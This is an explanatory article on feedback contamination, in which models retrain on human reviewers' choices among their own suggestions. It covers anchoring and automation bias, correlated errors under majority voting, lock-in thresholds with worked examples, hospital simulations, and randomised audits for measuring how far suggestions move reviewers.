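# Feedback contamination when a system retrains on human choices among its own suggestions

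## How a system learns from human choices among its own suggestions

Feedback contamination is a fault in training data. It arises when a machine-learning system suggests answers to people, records which ones they accept, and then trains on those records as though the people had decided alone. In fact, the system's choice of what to show them affected their decisions. The problem can occur wherever software collects people's judgements of its own output, including in data-labelling tools, code editors, search engines and film recommenders.

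A *suggestion*, or *candidate*, is an answer or item that the system proposes to a person. The *reviewer* is the person whose decision on it is recorded. This may be a paid annotator, an expert, or an ordinary user who clicks on an item without thinking of the click as a review. The reviewer's role distinguishes this process from training on synthetic data, where a model's output can enter the next training set with no person in between. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) discusses training on synthetic data as a separate feedback loop.

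### One retraining round

For example, a company might sort incident reports into "defect" (the product failed) and "user error" (the customer misused it). A model classifies each report, then an employee checks the classification.

The model reads a report and computes a score for each class, roughly an estimate of how likely that class is to be right. The interface might then show the reviewer only the top-scoring class, or both classes with their scores. The reviewer accepts, rejects or edits the suggestion. The system stores this decision in a form usable for training, such as a label or a reward. A label gives the right answer for the report ("user error"), while a reward is a number that grades what the model did, for instance 1 for an accepted suggestion and 0 for a rejected one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that it reproduces the stored labels more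 often, or receives more reward on average, and the updated model scores the next batch of reports. One such cycle is a *retraining round*. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) describes the same loop as prediction, interaction and retraining.

*Exposure* means which candidates the system showed, to whom and in what position. If a log omits exposure, analysts cannot tell whether reviewers passed over a candidate or never saw it. The *acceptance rate* is the share of shown suggestions that reviewers accept, for whatever reason.

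The cycle is easy to see in annotation tools, which people use to label text, images or video as training data. In many of these tools, a model now drafts the labels first. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) describe the annotator's job as changing from creating labels to verifying and refining them. In their tool, draft segments appear on a timeline beneath the video. The annotator copies them into a workspace, moves the boundaries and corrects the class.

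A code completion tool displays a proposed continuation, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke, types over it or ignores it. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on interaction data from individual users of its Copilot assistant, including outputs they accepted or modified, unless they opted out. Cursor, a rival editor, completes a whole round of retraining in about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Acceptance rate is a natural target for such a system, but it can mislead developers. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub built the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a large volume of short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts the characters that stay in the code after the programmer has accepted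 them.

A recommender shows a user a few items from a catalogue of thousands and treats a click, a purchase or a rating as evidence of what the user likes. Users seldom reject an item explicitly. They ignore most of the items they are shown, and the system gets no reaction to items it doesn't show.

### Why people use suggestions

The usual reason for giving annotators draft labels is speed. In the video study by Gutiérrez and colleagues, 18 volunteers each labelled five videos with draft segments and five without, and the drafts cut annotation time by 35% for 72% of them. Another reason is consistency, since a dataset labelled by many people is of little use if each applies a different standard. Both arguments go back at least to the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English from the early 1990s. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues,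 2016) recounts that the treebank's makers found correcting a program's output to be faster, more consistent and better than annotating from scratch.

It is harder to show that suggestions help novices. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. In the main experiment, workers who saw tags from a language model felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they were no faster and failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as the other workers.

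A reviewer who checks a suggestion saves time by not working out the answer from scratch, but the resulting label is then not independent evidence about the item. When Berzak and colleagues repeated the Treebank comparison with newer programs, reviewed suggestions no longer had a quality advantage. Where the reviewed and from-scratch labels differed, judges who did not know which was which preferred the from-scratch label in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the program and the type of label. The disadvantage came mostly from labels on which the two programs disagreed. Where both programs gave the same answer and a reviewer approved it, the result was about as good as unassisted work. Suggestions may therefore do little harm to label quality where the model is accurate, but someone has to identify those cases.

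### Selection and influence

Contamination enters the record through *selection*, because reviewers can choose only among the candidates the system shows, and through *influence*, because seeing a candidate changes how they judge it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, make much the same distinction for automated decisions in general. In some loops, the decision determines which data are collected. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. In others, the decision changes the person or the outcome. For example, a borrower whom the model rates as risky may be charged a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

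Selection matters most when there are many candidates and little space to show them. Researchers who study recommenders usually call the result *exposure bias*. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) defines it in terms of users seeing only part of the catalogue, so that a missing click does not always mean dislike. (The survey uses "selection bias" to refer instead to users' freedom to choose which items they rate.) *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) notes that exposure bias can also come from competition, when some items tend to appear beside popular alternatives and others beside unpopular ones.

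Identifying a suggestion's influence requires comparing two judgements by the same reviewer. The *unaided judgement* is what the reviewer decides without having seen the system's suggestion for that item, and the *assisted judgement* is what the reviewer decides after seeing it. The two can differ for several reasons. *Anchoring* is the tendency for a value or answer seen first to influence later judgements, and psychologists have documented it since the 1970s in settings that involve no machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines *automation bias* as the human tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. It is the only psychological bias that the European Union's AI Act names, according to the paper. Effort also matters, because accepting a suggestion is usually less work than correcting it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025)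 reports a weak tendency among annotators to under-report errors in a model's draft and so reduce their workload.

Reviewers can still catch the system's errors. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that its student annotators corrected many wrong suggestions, but warns that a run of good ones may build enough trust to let later errors through. Suggestions can also improve a reviewer's judgement by recalling a rule or pointing to a line that a quick reading missed, though the resulting judgement is still not independent of the system.

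*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film-recommendation site, that measured the effect of recommending a film separately from the effect of bringing it to mind. The experiment took the 750 films that the site rated highest for each user and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It did not recommend films from the second, but surveys asked users what they expected of them, which brought the titles to mind without endorsing them. The control group got neither treatment. Over six months, with more than 1,000 users, people watched 1.2% of the control films. The surveys added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added 1.8. The split is rough, since a survey question and a place in a list of recommendations may not hold attention equally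 well. The surveys also showed that when users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectation of its quality towards the site's own prediction. If a recommender retrains on the resulting views and ratings, its training data therefore partly reflects its own earlier predictions.

### Why more reviewers do not average it out

All training data contain mistakes, but many of them do little harm. One reviewer might hit the wrong key, and another might misread a date. If such mistakes are independent, a majority vote among several reviewers will correct most of them. For example, if five reviewers each err 10% of the time on a two-way choice, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

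That calculation assumes that reviewers make errors independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that majority voting relies on this assumption, which fails when all five reviewers see the same suggestion. If the suggestion leads each of them to the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, and a larger panel is wrong more often. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that when annotators share biases in how they treat demographic groups, majority voting in a small crowd accumulates the bias.

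The errors are also biased toward the model's own output. Berzak and colleagues tested two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Both got about 82% of words correct when scored against labels that people wrote from scratch. When annotators instead made the labels by correcting the first parser's output, the first parser scored 89% and the second 85%. When they corrected the second parser's output, the second scored 88% and the first 84%. Random slips would have lowered both scores without favouring either parser. This bias is a serious problem for retraining because random slips don't push the model in any consistent direction, whereas accepting a model's mistake reinforces it.

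Schroeder and colleagues tested how suggestions affect majority votes. Five crowdworkers tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three applied it. Without suggestions, these majorities applied 40% of the tags that the language model GPT-4 had proposed. When other workers saw the proposals, their majorities applied between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The share of proposed tags that all five workers applied rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and a project manager could mistake the higher agreement for higher quality. Having five reviewers per item, a common precaution against noise, gave little protection against the influence of the suggestions. However, the task was subjective, unaided workers agreed only modestly on it, and specialists might be less influenced than crowdworkers were.

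Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study quality control in which a platform keeps asking more people or models whether a label is right. If two judges in a row approve a label, it may be correct, or it may be wrong and the judges may share a bias in its favour. They prove that a method can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if it ignores this shared bias and treats the judgements as independent. Under some conditions, no number of repeat inspections can distinguish the two cases.

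Even a correlation that looks mild can greatly reduce the evidence that reviewers' votes provide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines ten AI judges whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, and finds that together they provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation, gives the same result to within rounding. As n grows, the formula approaches a limit of 1/ρ, so at this correlation even an unlimited panel would provide less evidence than five independent judges. The figure for AI judges does not carry over to people, but the same mechanism applies because reviewers who have all read the same suggestion share a source of error.

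Adding reviewers does not solve the selection problem. If a hundred people see the same shortlist, the system still gets no verdicts on the options left off it.

### The incident-report example

Suppose people disagree about how to label one type of report the company receives. Without a suggestion, 20% of reviewers would label a report of this type "user error" and 80% would label it "defect". The model always suggests "user error".

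Selection hardly matters here because the reviewer can choose either of the two classes, so any contamination comes from influence. Some reviewers will adopt the suggestion, and the rest will judge as they would have alone. The chance that a reviewer adopts it is the *adoption probability*, *a*, and the course of the next retraining rounds depends on it. The company cannot determine *a* from its log, because an accepted "user error" looks the same whether the reviewer already held that view or went along with the suggestion.

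## When retraining amplifies an error and when it corrects it

What happens to the company's error depends on both the adoption probability *a* and how the model learns from a mixed set of labels. Given identical labels, one kind of model repeats the error forever, while another loses most of it within five rounds.

### The lock-in condition

Suppose *a* is 0.6. (Estimating it takes an experiment, which a later section describes.) Out of 100 reviewers who see the suggestion "user error", 60 adopt it. The other 40 judge independently, and 20% of them, or 8 people, choose "user error" anyway. If *p* stands for the unaided share of "user error" labels, here 0.2, the assisted share is

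a + (1 − a)p = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Suppose also that the model cannot tell reports of this type apart, so it must learn one label for them all. Most classifiers output the most likely class, here the majority label in the training data. "User error" makes up 68% of the labels, so the retrained model suggests it every time. The next reviewers respond as the last ones did, and the share is 68% again. Neither more rounds nor more reports will remove the error.

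The error locks in when a + (1 − a)p > 0.5, where a is the adoption probability and p is the share of reviewers who would say "user error" unaided. This rearranges to a > (0.5 − p)/(1 − p), so for p = 0.2 the threshold is 0.375. Below it, one round of retraining changes the suggestion to "defect". The threshold falls as more reviewers would make the error unaided. It is about 0.17 if 40% would and about 0.47 if only 5% would. When a is above 0.5, the loop can preserve even an error that no reviewer would make unaided.

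A model can instead reproduce the label shares in its training data. It then suggests "user error" for 68% of these reports, picked at random, and "defect" for the other 32%. If reviewers adopt either suggestion with the same probability *a*, the new "user error" share is *a* times the old share plus (1 − *a*)*p*. With *a* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.2, each round multiplies the share's distance from 0.2 by 0.6. If the model trains only on the latest round, the share over five rounds falls from 0.68 to 0.49, 0.37, 0.30 and 0.26. If it trains on all the rounds, the share in the pooled labels is still 0.48 after five, because the old contaminated labels stay in the pool.

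Reviewers correct some of the errors in either case. If "defect" is the right answer, 32% of the assisted labels are right, compared with none of the original suggestions. The majority rule discards that improvement. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, instead assume that each new model matches the quality of the assisted decisions it learned from. Under that assumption, if people improve on the suggestions at every level of model quality, the models get better until they reach a stable point, and if people make the suggestions worse, quality falls with successive rounds of retraining.

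To test which happens, researchers gave 1,408 people a packing puzzle with a computable best answer. Participants reached 89% of the best possible value when given suggestions worth 72%, and 93% when given suggestions worth 92%. The second gain was too small to distinguish from zero, so a retrained system would settle at around 92%, barely above the 91% that people managed with no suggestions. This path is inferred from separate groups, not observed over successive rounds of retraining. The researchers later trained models on the participants' answers to check that the quality levels they had tested were realistic, but they did not give those models to new participants.

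Tests on language models also suggest that the learning rule matters, although they involve no reviewers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and trained each generation on the output of the one before. When the models learned to imitate that output, the traits mostly persisted or faded, and only 12 of the 270 runs in one set showed amplification. They also tested direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Traits could then grow round after round, sometimes to an extreme, when the newer model's answers always counted as preferred and training continued from the previous model's weights. Imitation is roughly like reproducing label shares, while a preference signal can push a model past them.

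### How many unaided labels break the loop

The company could have some reviewers label reports without seeing a suggestion. If a fraction *u* of the training labels comes from them, the share of "user error" becomes

(1 − u)[a + (1 − a)p] + up = p + (1 − u)a(1 − p).

Adding unaided labels therefore has the same effect as lowering the adoption probability from *a* to (1 − u)a. With a = 0.6, that product falls below 0.375 once *u* exceeds 0.375. (The two figures coincide only because *a* happens to be 0.6.)

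| Adoption probability *a* | "User error" share with no unaided labels | Unaided fraction needed to break the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | over 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | over 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | over 53% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | over 62.5% |

These are large fractions for a company that introduced suggestions to save labour, but it may not need them for long. At u = 0.4, the "user error" share drops to 0.49 and the model switches to "defect". Reviewers now adopt that suggestion, and in the next round the share falls to 0.13. If the company then stopped collecting unaided labels, the share would fall further, to 0.08, because the loop now reinforces the right answer.

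It also makes reviewers look more united than they are, with 92% choosing "defect" when only 80% would do so unaided. It would reinforce "defect" just as strongly if that label became wrong. Suppose the product is redesigned, and 80% of unaided reviewers would now choose "user error". With the model suggesting "defect", only 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of assisted labels would be "user error", so the model would keep suggesting "defect". A company that stops collecting unaided labels after fixing one error therefore has no protection against later ones.

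The threshold is sharp only when there are many labels. With 200 labels per round and u = 0.4, the expected majority for "defect" is so small that random variation can reverse it, and the model switches about 60% of the time. At u = 0.5, it switches about 95% of the time.

A model that reproduces label shares has no threshold, because any unaided fraction above zero eventually brings it back to 0.2, even if reviewers adopt every suggestion. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. Training on every mixture of generated and fresh real pictures improved the initial model, even though nothing marked which pictures were real. Only training on generated pictures alone made it worse. This result does not apply to a majority classifier. In the incident example, an unaided fraction of 30% would leave the suggestion unchanged.

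### What changes when the assumptions fail

The calculation gives every label equal weight. If the company counts each unaided label three times, the fraction of unaided labels it needs at a = 0.6 falls from 37.5% to about 17%. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), which studies models that train on fresh real data mixed with their predecessors' output, finds that unweighted mixing is always suboptimal and that the real data must have a minimum weight to prevent collapse. However, heavy weights also give a few careless unaided labels a large influence.

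Old labels also affect retraining. Suppose the company has already stored ten contaminated rounds and keeps training on everything. Reversing the majority among the pooled labels would take more than thirty further rounds if half of all new labels were unaided, and more than six if all of them were. Discarding or down-weighting the contaminated rounds would be much quicker, provided the log shows which they are.

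The next assumption is that *a* stays constant. Reviewers who have seen many good suggestions may check less, so that a dose that was sufficient last year no longer is. They may also adopt one answer more readily than the other. If they adopt "user error" with probability 0.6 but "defect" with probability 0.3, perhaps because a defect means more paperwork, even a model that reproduces shares settles at 0.30 instead of 0.2. Differences between reviewers matter less, since the formula needs only the average. But the average must be taken over labels, so a reviewer who accepts every suggestion within a second counts for more because they produce more labels.

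The formula also assumes that reviewers are independent. If they discuss cases, or if all the unaided labels come from one team with its own habits, the actual share can differ greatly from the expected one. Majority voting does not help, because with five reviewers per report it raises the 68% share to 81%.

A more serious failure occurs when each side of the loop mistakes the other for an independent source. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI adviser and N − 1 users, all estimating the same quantity. The adviser learns from the users' beliefs, the users learn from the adviser, and nobody accounts for their own earlier opinions coming back to them. If λ₁ is the adviser's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the adviser, the group becomes confident in a false value whenever (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough,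 even though every user keeps receiving accurate but noisy new measurements. Real users check facts and discount what they hear, so the threshold is best read as a warning about double counting.

Finally, *p* may move if working with the system changes what people think on their own, and unaided labels would then no longer be a fixed reference point. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies users whose tastes drift towards whatever a model produces. When the model trains only on outputs those users picked, an option with a large enough initial lead takes over completely. Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source leads to a single stable outcome whatever the starting point. Because this stability depends on the outside source being fixed, the company would want some of its unaided labels from people who don't use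 the system at all.

People can also change what they report. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, consider applicants who adjust their applications to suit the latest model. The model then labels these applicants for the next round of training. The acceptance rate rises every round, and if human labels are too scarce, it approaches 100%. In many of their datasets, one human label for every 20 model labels was too few.

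### Why faithful sampling limits the growth of bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a loop without a reviewer. Their motivating example is photographs on the internet, which some people tag by hand and others tag with a model. Each round adds *m* human-labelled and *k* model-labelled items to a pool, and the next model trains on the whole pool. In the terms used above, *a* is 1, and the unaided fraction *u* of the new labels is m/(m + k).

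One example uses photographs of women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always picks the most likely label tags every new photograph "nurse", so the imbalance grows. A model that samples labels in proportion to the data tags a random two thirds as nurses, so the ratio stays the same.

Their main theorem bounds how far such a loop can drift. Let δ be the largest gap between the label shares a model outputs and those in its training data, and let b be the long-run gap between its output and the human labels. Only the model-labelled share of the pool, 1 − u, carries the gap, so the training data inherit at most (1 − u)b. The model then adds at most δ. So b ≤ δ + (1 − u)b, which gives b ≤ δ/u, or δ(m + k)/m in their notation. If 80% of new labels come from the model, bias can grow to at most five times δ, and if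 half do, to at most twice δ. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds.

A faithful sampler has a δ near zero, so multiplying it by five adds little error. A majority classifier can have a δ of almost 0.5, since it turns a 51% share into 100%. In the incident example, the locked-in error is a gap of 0.8 between a model that always suggests "user error" and people who choose it 20% of the time. The bound rules out a gap that size once 0.5/*u* is less than 0.8, which means *u* must exceed 0.625, the figure in the bottom row of the table.

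Their experiments show how much δ matters in practice:

- **Image classification.** Half the pictures were dogs, and the first model's share of dog predictions was close to that. Over 90 rounds it rose by 0.8 percentage points with 80% model labels and by 0.3 with 50%. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing.
- **Labelling people in photographs.** In activities where about 70% of the people carried the label "female", the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%. Activities with a male majority drifted the other way.
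- **Text completion.** The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When a small language model sampled its output, the average went from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the likeliest text, it went from 2.5 to 5.7, which is more than the predicted limit.

The photograph result is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to fix a loop with human labels alone, because half of the new labels were human and the bias still became nearly total. The image classifier also picked the most likely class, but it barely drifted. Taori and Hashimoto's explanation is that classifiers that fit their training labels almost perfectly tend to give varied answers on items they can't tell apart, in roughly the proportions of the training labels. The majority rule in the incident example is thus a worst case, and some real classifiers will behave more like samplers.

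If "defect" is right for every report of the type, a model that deliberately samples its suggestions to match the unaided shares will be wrong one time in five. Two similar reports may also get different suggestions, so reviewers will find the suggestions hard to trust.

### Simulations on hospital records

The loop can be worse in medicine, where a prediction can change the outcome itself. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the doctor may move the patient to palliative care. The patient then dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. A wrong prediction of survival does not make itself come true, because treatment does not save a patient who would have died anyway. The loop therefore adds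 errors to the data only by recording deaths of patients who could have survived.

The researchers simulated this with about 31,000 hospital stays, roughly 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model raised a false alarm, the simulation changed the patient's label to "died" with a probability representing the doctor's trust in the model. They set the model's initial false-positive rate, the share of survivors it wrongly flags, at 0.2, which means 180 false alarms among the 900 survivors in every 1,000 patients. At full trust, all 180 enter the training data as deaths, along with the 100 real ones.

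At full trust, the false-positive rate kept rising with each update. In the logistic-regression runs, the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of quality, hardly changed. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who died above a random survivor. The corrupted labels shifted the point at which the model raised an alarm but barely changed how it ranked patients, so a team that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

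Lower trust slowed the damage. The researchers also tested a setup in which doctors trusted the model less as its false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another. The second model's alarm threshold shifted in a way that made the model look better on the old data the doctors were using to judge it.

The choice of training data also mattered. Updates that used only the latest batch did worst, while full retraining on all records, including those from before deployment, was among the best methods. Retraining on only the past year, which earlier work had recommended for keeping up with changes in hospital practice, was among the worst. Keeping old data therefore helps when they are clean. In the incident example, the stored rounds were contaminated, so keeping them prolonged the error.

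A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), mostly assumes that people fully trust the model, but one comparison varies how often they accept its errors. It compares a model with a false-positive rate of 0.2, half of whose false alarms became labels, with a model with a rate of 0.1, all of whose false alarms became labels. Both had about the same number of corrupted labels at the first update, yet the first model held up considerably better. Random corrections by people leave some correct labels among every kind of error, while lowering the false-positive rate with a stricter threshold removes only the borderline errors. Reviewers who judge independently even half the time therefore help more than one would expect from the number of errors alone.

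The follow-up also found that, at a false-positive rate of 0.2, large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models, and that standard methods of preventing overfitting slowed the decline. Taori and Hashimoto, by contrast, stabilised their text model by making it overfit. The results probably differ because of the labels. Taori and Hashimoto's loop receives fresh human labels each round, and the main risk is that the model exaggerates the proportions it finds in the data. In the hospital simulation, the labels themselves contain errors, always in the same direction, so a model that fits them closely learns those errors.

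Cleaning the data afterwards proved difficult. On hospital data, the best remedy was to discard every new case the model had flagged. Giving suspect labels less weight, or dropping only the flagged cases the model was least sure of, worked less well. On a credit-risk dataset, the researchers tested three methods for picking out individual corrupted labels, and none did better than chance.

Both papers describe worst cases, and evidence from a working hospital system is milder. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, which warns staff at a Toronto hospital that a patient may be deteriorating. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. Contamination in this setting mostly works in the opposite direction, because a successful alert prevents the event that would have shown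 it was right. The researchers simulated retraining using rates informed by the follow-up and estimated that each round would change AUC by less than 2%, though the changes add up over time.

### A test with human annotators

Simulations have to assume how people respond to suggestions, but Tilman Beck and colleagues measured their responses in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. In the study, 21 students labelled tweets by the attitude each expressed towards pandemic measures. A model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets supplied the suggestions. One group of seven saw no suggestions, and another saw suggestions from this fixed model. For the last group, the model retrained separately for each student after every ten labels during the second half of the task.

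| Group | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' κ) |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | .71 | .48 |
| Fixed model | .91 | .78 |
| Retrained model | .83 | .65 |

Accuracy means a match with the experts on 60 control tweets, and Fleiss' κ measures agreement beyond chance. If retraining had led students to accept more and more suggestions, the acceptance rate should have risen. It went from 68% to 69% in the retrained group and from 73% to 72% in the fixed group. Beck and colleagues conclude that there was no general amplification.

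Individual students varied widely around the averages, and the differences grew once retraining began. One student's model moved away from the original, and that student accepted fewer of its suggestions. Another student's model stayed close to the original, and that student accepted the most. The researchers also excluded a student in the retrained group who had spent under a second on each tweet and accepted nearly everything. The exclusion was reasonable for measuring label quality, but a company might not notice a reviewer like this, whose behaviour is the kind most likely to lock in an error.

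The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how students handle bad suggestions, because 97% of the suggestions on the control tweets were right in the fixed group and 94% in the retrained group. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored above the average in either group. The control tweets came from the same 200 tweets used to train the model. Its accuracy was only 68% on expert-labelled tweets held out of training, so it probably made far more mistakes on the new tweets, which had no expert labels to check against.

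The design also gave amplification little chance to appear. It had a single retraining phase, with six students left in the group. All 200 expert labels stayed in the training data, and each student added at most 70, so at least 74% of the labels came from people who had seen no suggestion. That is above the 62.5% that would correct the error in the incident example even if reviewers adopted every suggestion. A company that retrains for months, mostly on assisted labels, would be far below that level.

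## Measuring how far suggestions move reviewers' judgements

To estimate the adoption probability *a*, the company has to run an experiment. It withholds the suggestion on some reports, shows a deliberately different one on others, and compares the decisions.

### A randomised audit

The audit can run during normal work:

1. Sort reports into types using only information available before review, such as the product and the customer's description.
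2. Assign each report at random to one of three groups. Most reports keep the model's real suggestion, perhaps 5% carry none, and another 5% carry the opposite class.
3. Give every reviewer reports from all three groups, but never the same report twice, because a reviewer may remember the earlier answer.
4. Record the group, the suggestion, the reviewer and the decision.
5. Compare the share of "user error" decisions across the groups, separately for each type of report.
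6. Have a second person check the reports with opposite suggestions before anyone acts on them, and leave the original decisions out of the training data.

Reports have to be assigned at random to be shown with or without a suggestion. If the tool instead hides its suggestion whenever the model's confidence is low, the unaided labels come from harder reports than the aided ones. Comparing aided and unaided labels would then mix up the effect of the suggestion with the difficulty of the report.

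Researchers have withheld advice at random even in court. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a trial that randomised whether a judge received a computer-generated risk assessment in a pretrial case. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Giving a judge deliberately wrong advice would be indefensible, but a second real model can supply the different suggestion, as the second parser did for Berzak and colleagues. The two models may share errors, however, and comparing their suggestions cannot reveal the influence of a shared error, so the group without suggestions is still needed.

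For the reports in the running example, suppose the audit gives these figures:

| Suggestion shown | Share choosing "user error" |
|---|---|
| "User error" | 68% |
| None | 20% |
| "Defect" | 8% |

A suggestion of "user error" can only change the answers of the 80% who would otherwise have said "defect". It moved 48 percentage points' worth of them, so

a = (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.6.

The gap between the two groups that saw suggestions gives the same figure, 0.68 − 0.08 = 0.6. Reviewers who judge independently choose "user error" equally often in both groups, so the subtraction cancels their choices and leaves the share of reviewers who followed the suggestion.

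The two estimates match because these reviewers adopt either suggestion equally readily. A suggestion of "defect" could move only the 20% who would otherwise have said "user error", and it moved 12 points, or 60% of them. If "defect" is the right answer, the reviewers adopt wrong suggestions as readily as right ones. Had they adopted "user error" with probability 0.6 but "defect" with probability 0.3, the gap would have been 0.54, the average of the two probabilities weighted by the share of reviewers each suggestion could move (80% and 20%). The company needs the group without suggestions to estimate the two probabilities separately.

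With 200 decisions in each group, the gap gives an estimate of *a* with a 95% margin of about ±0.075. The whole range, 0.53 to 0.67, is above the lock-in threshold of 0.375, so the company can be confident that retraining will not remove this error. The separate estimate for "defect" is much rougher, 0.4 to 0.8, because so few reviewers were available to be moved.

### Why one overall figure is not enough

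An average adoption rate over all reports can hide a locked-in error. Suppose reviewers adopt the suggestion with probability 0.6 on one type of report and 0.1 on another, equally common type. The average is 0.35, which looks safe because it is below a threshold of 0.375, but the rate for the first type is well above it. The threshold also differs between types.

Reviewers also differ in how often they follow suggestions. An *a* of 0.6 could mean that everyone follows the suggestion 60% of the time, or that 60% of reviewers always follow it and the rest never do. If all of them label the same number of reports, the training data look the same either way. But in the first case the company has to change the interface or the task, while in the second it can retrain or reassign particular people, or give their labels less weight.

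Estimates for individuals need a lot of data. If a reviewer has handled only 20 reports in each group, the margin of error on an *a* of 0.6 is about 0.24 either way. A hierarchical model reduces the risk of singling somebody out by chance, because it pulls a reviewer's estimate towards the average across reviewers when there is little data on that person.

### Acceptance and agreement

Most companies already track how often reviewers accept suggestions and how often reviewers agree with each other. Both figures rise when suggestions get better, but they can rise just as much when reviewers copy the suggestions.

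In the running example, 92% of reviewers accept the suggestion "defect" when *a* is 0.6, and 92% also accept "user error" when *a* is 0.9 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). Two randomly chosen reviewers agree 85% of the time in both cases, compared with 68% when they see no suggestion. Yet if "defect" is right, 92% of the labels are correct in the first case and 8% in the second. A weaker influence can lower agreement. When the model suggests "user error" and *a* is 0.6, agreement drops to 56%, because the suggestion splits a group that would mostly have chosen "defect".

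Research teams have still relied on agreement. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) came close to running a withholding test. Two annotators checked a language model's emotion labels on 40 short Polish texts, then labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the model's labels. In the published scores, each annotator agreed slightly more with the model (0.80 and 0.82) than with the other annotator (0.79). Either a good model or two annotators relying on the same suggestions would produce that pattern.

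### Crowdworkers and inflated model scores

Schroeder and colleagues, whose results on majority votes came up earlier, also varied how the suggestions appeared. Their crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations, and each worked under one condition only. A control group saw no suggestions, and the others saw the model's tags in one of three forms:

- a line of text under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags"
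- the same line, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- highlighting on the suggested options in the answer form itself.

As reported earlier, when workers saw GPT-4's tags, the share of those tags applied by a majority of a five-worker panel roughly doubled. When a tag counted only if four of the five workers applied it, the share still rose from 24% to between 56% and 65%. Highlighting produced the most unanimous panels. Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found the tags or how long they took.

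Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's tags. They may have spent part of the added time answering an extra question that asked them to rate the suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the tagged excerpts. The excerpts came from conversations about Covid-19 in New York, and one tag marked speakers who had based their health decisions on data. Without suggestions, a majority of reviewers applied this tag to 4 of the 200 excerpts. When reviewers saw GPT-4's tags as text, a majority applied it to 19.

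The influence also affects a model's measured performance when a team scores the model against labels that reviewers made while looking at its output. Teams usually score tagging tasks with *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Precision* (P) is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the reference labels, and *recall* (R) is the share of the reference labels that the model found. F1 equals 2PR / (P + R). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either quantity is low, so a model cannot score well by applying every label or by applying only the few it is most confident in.

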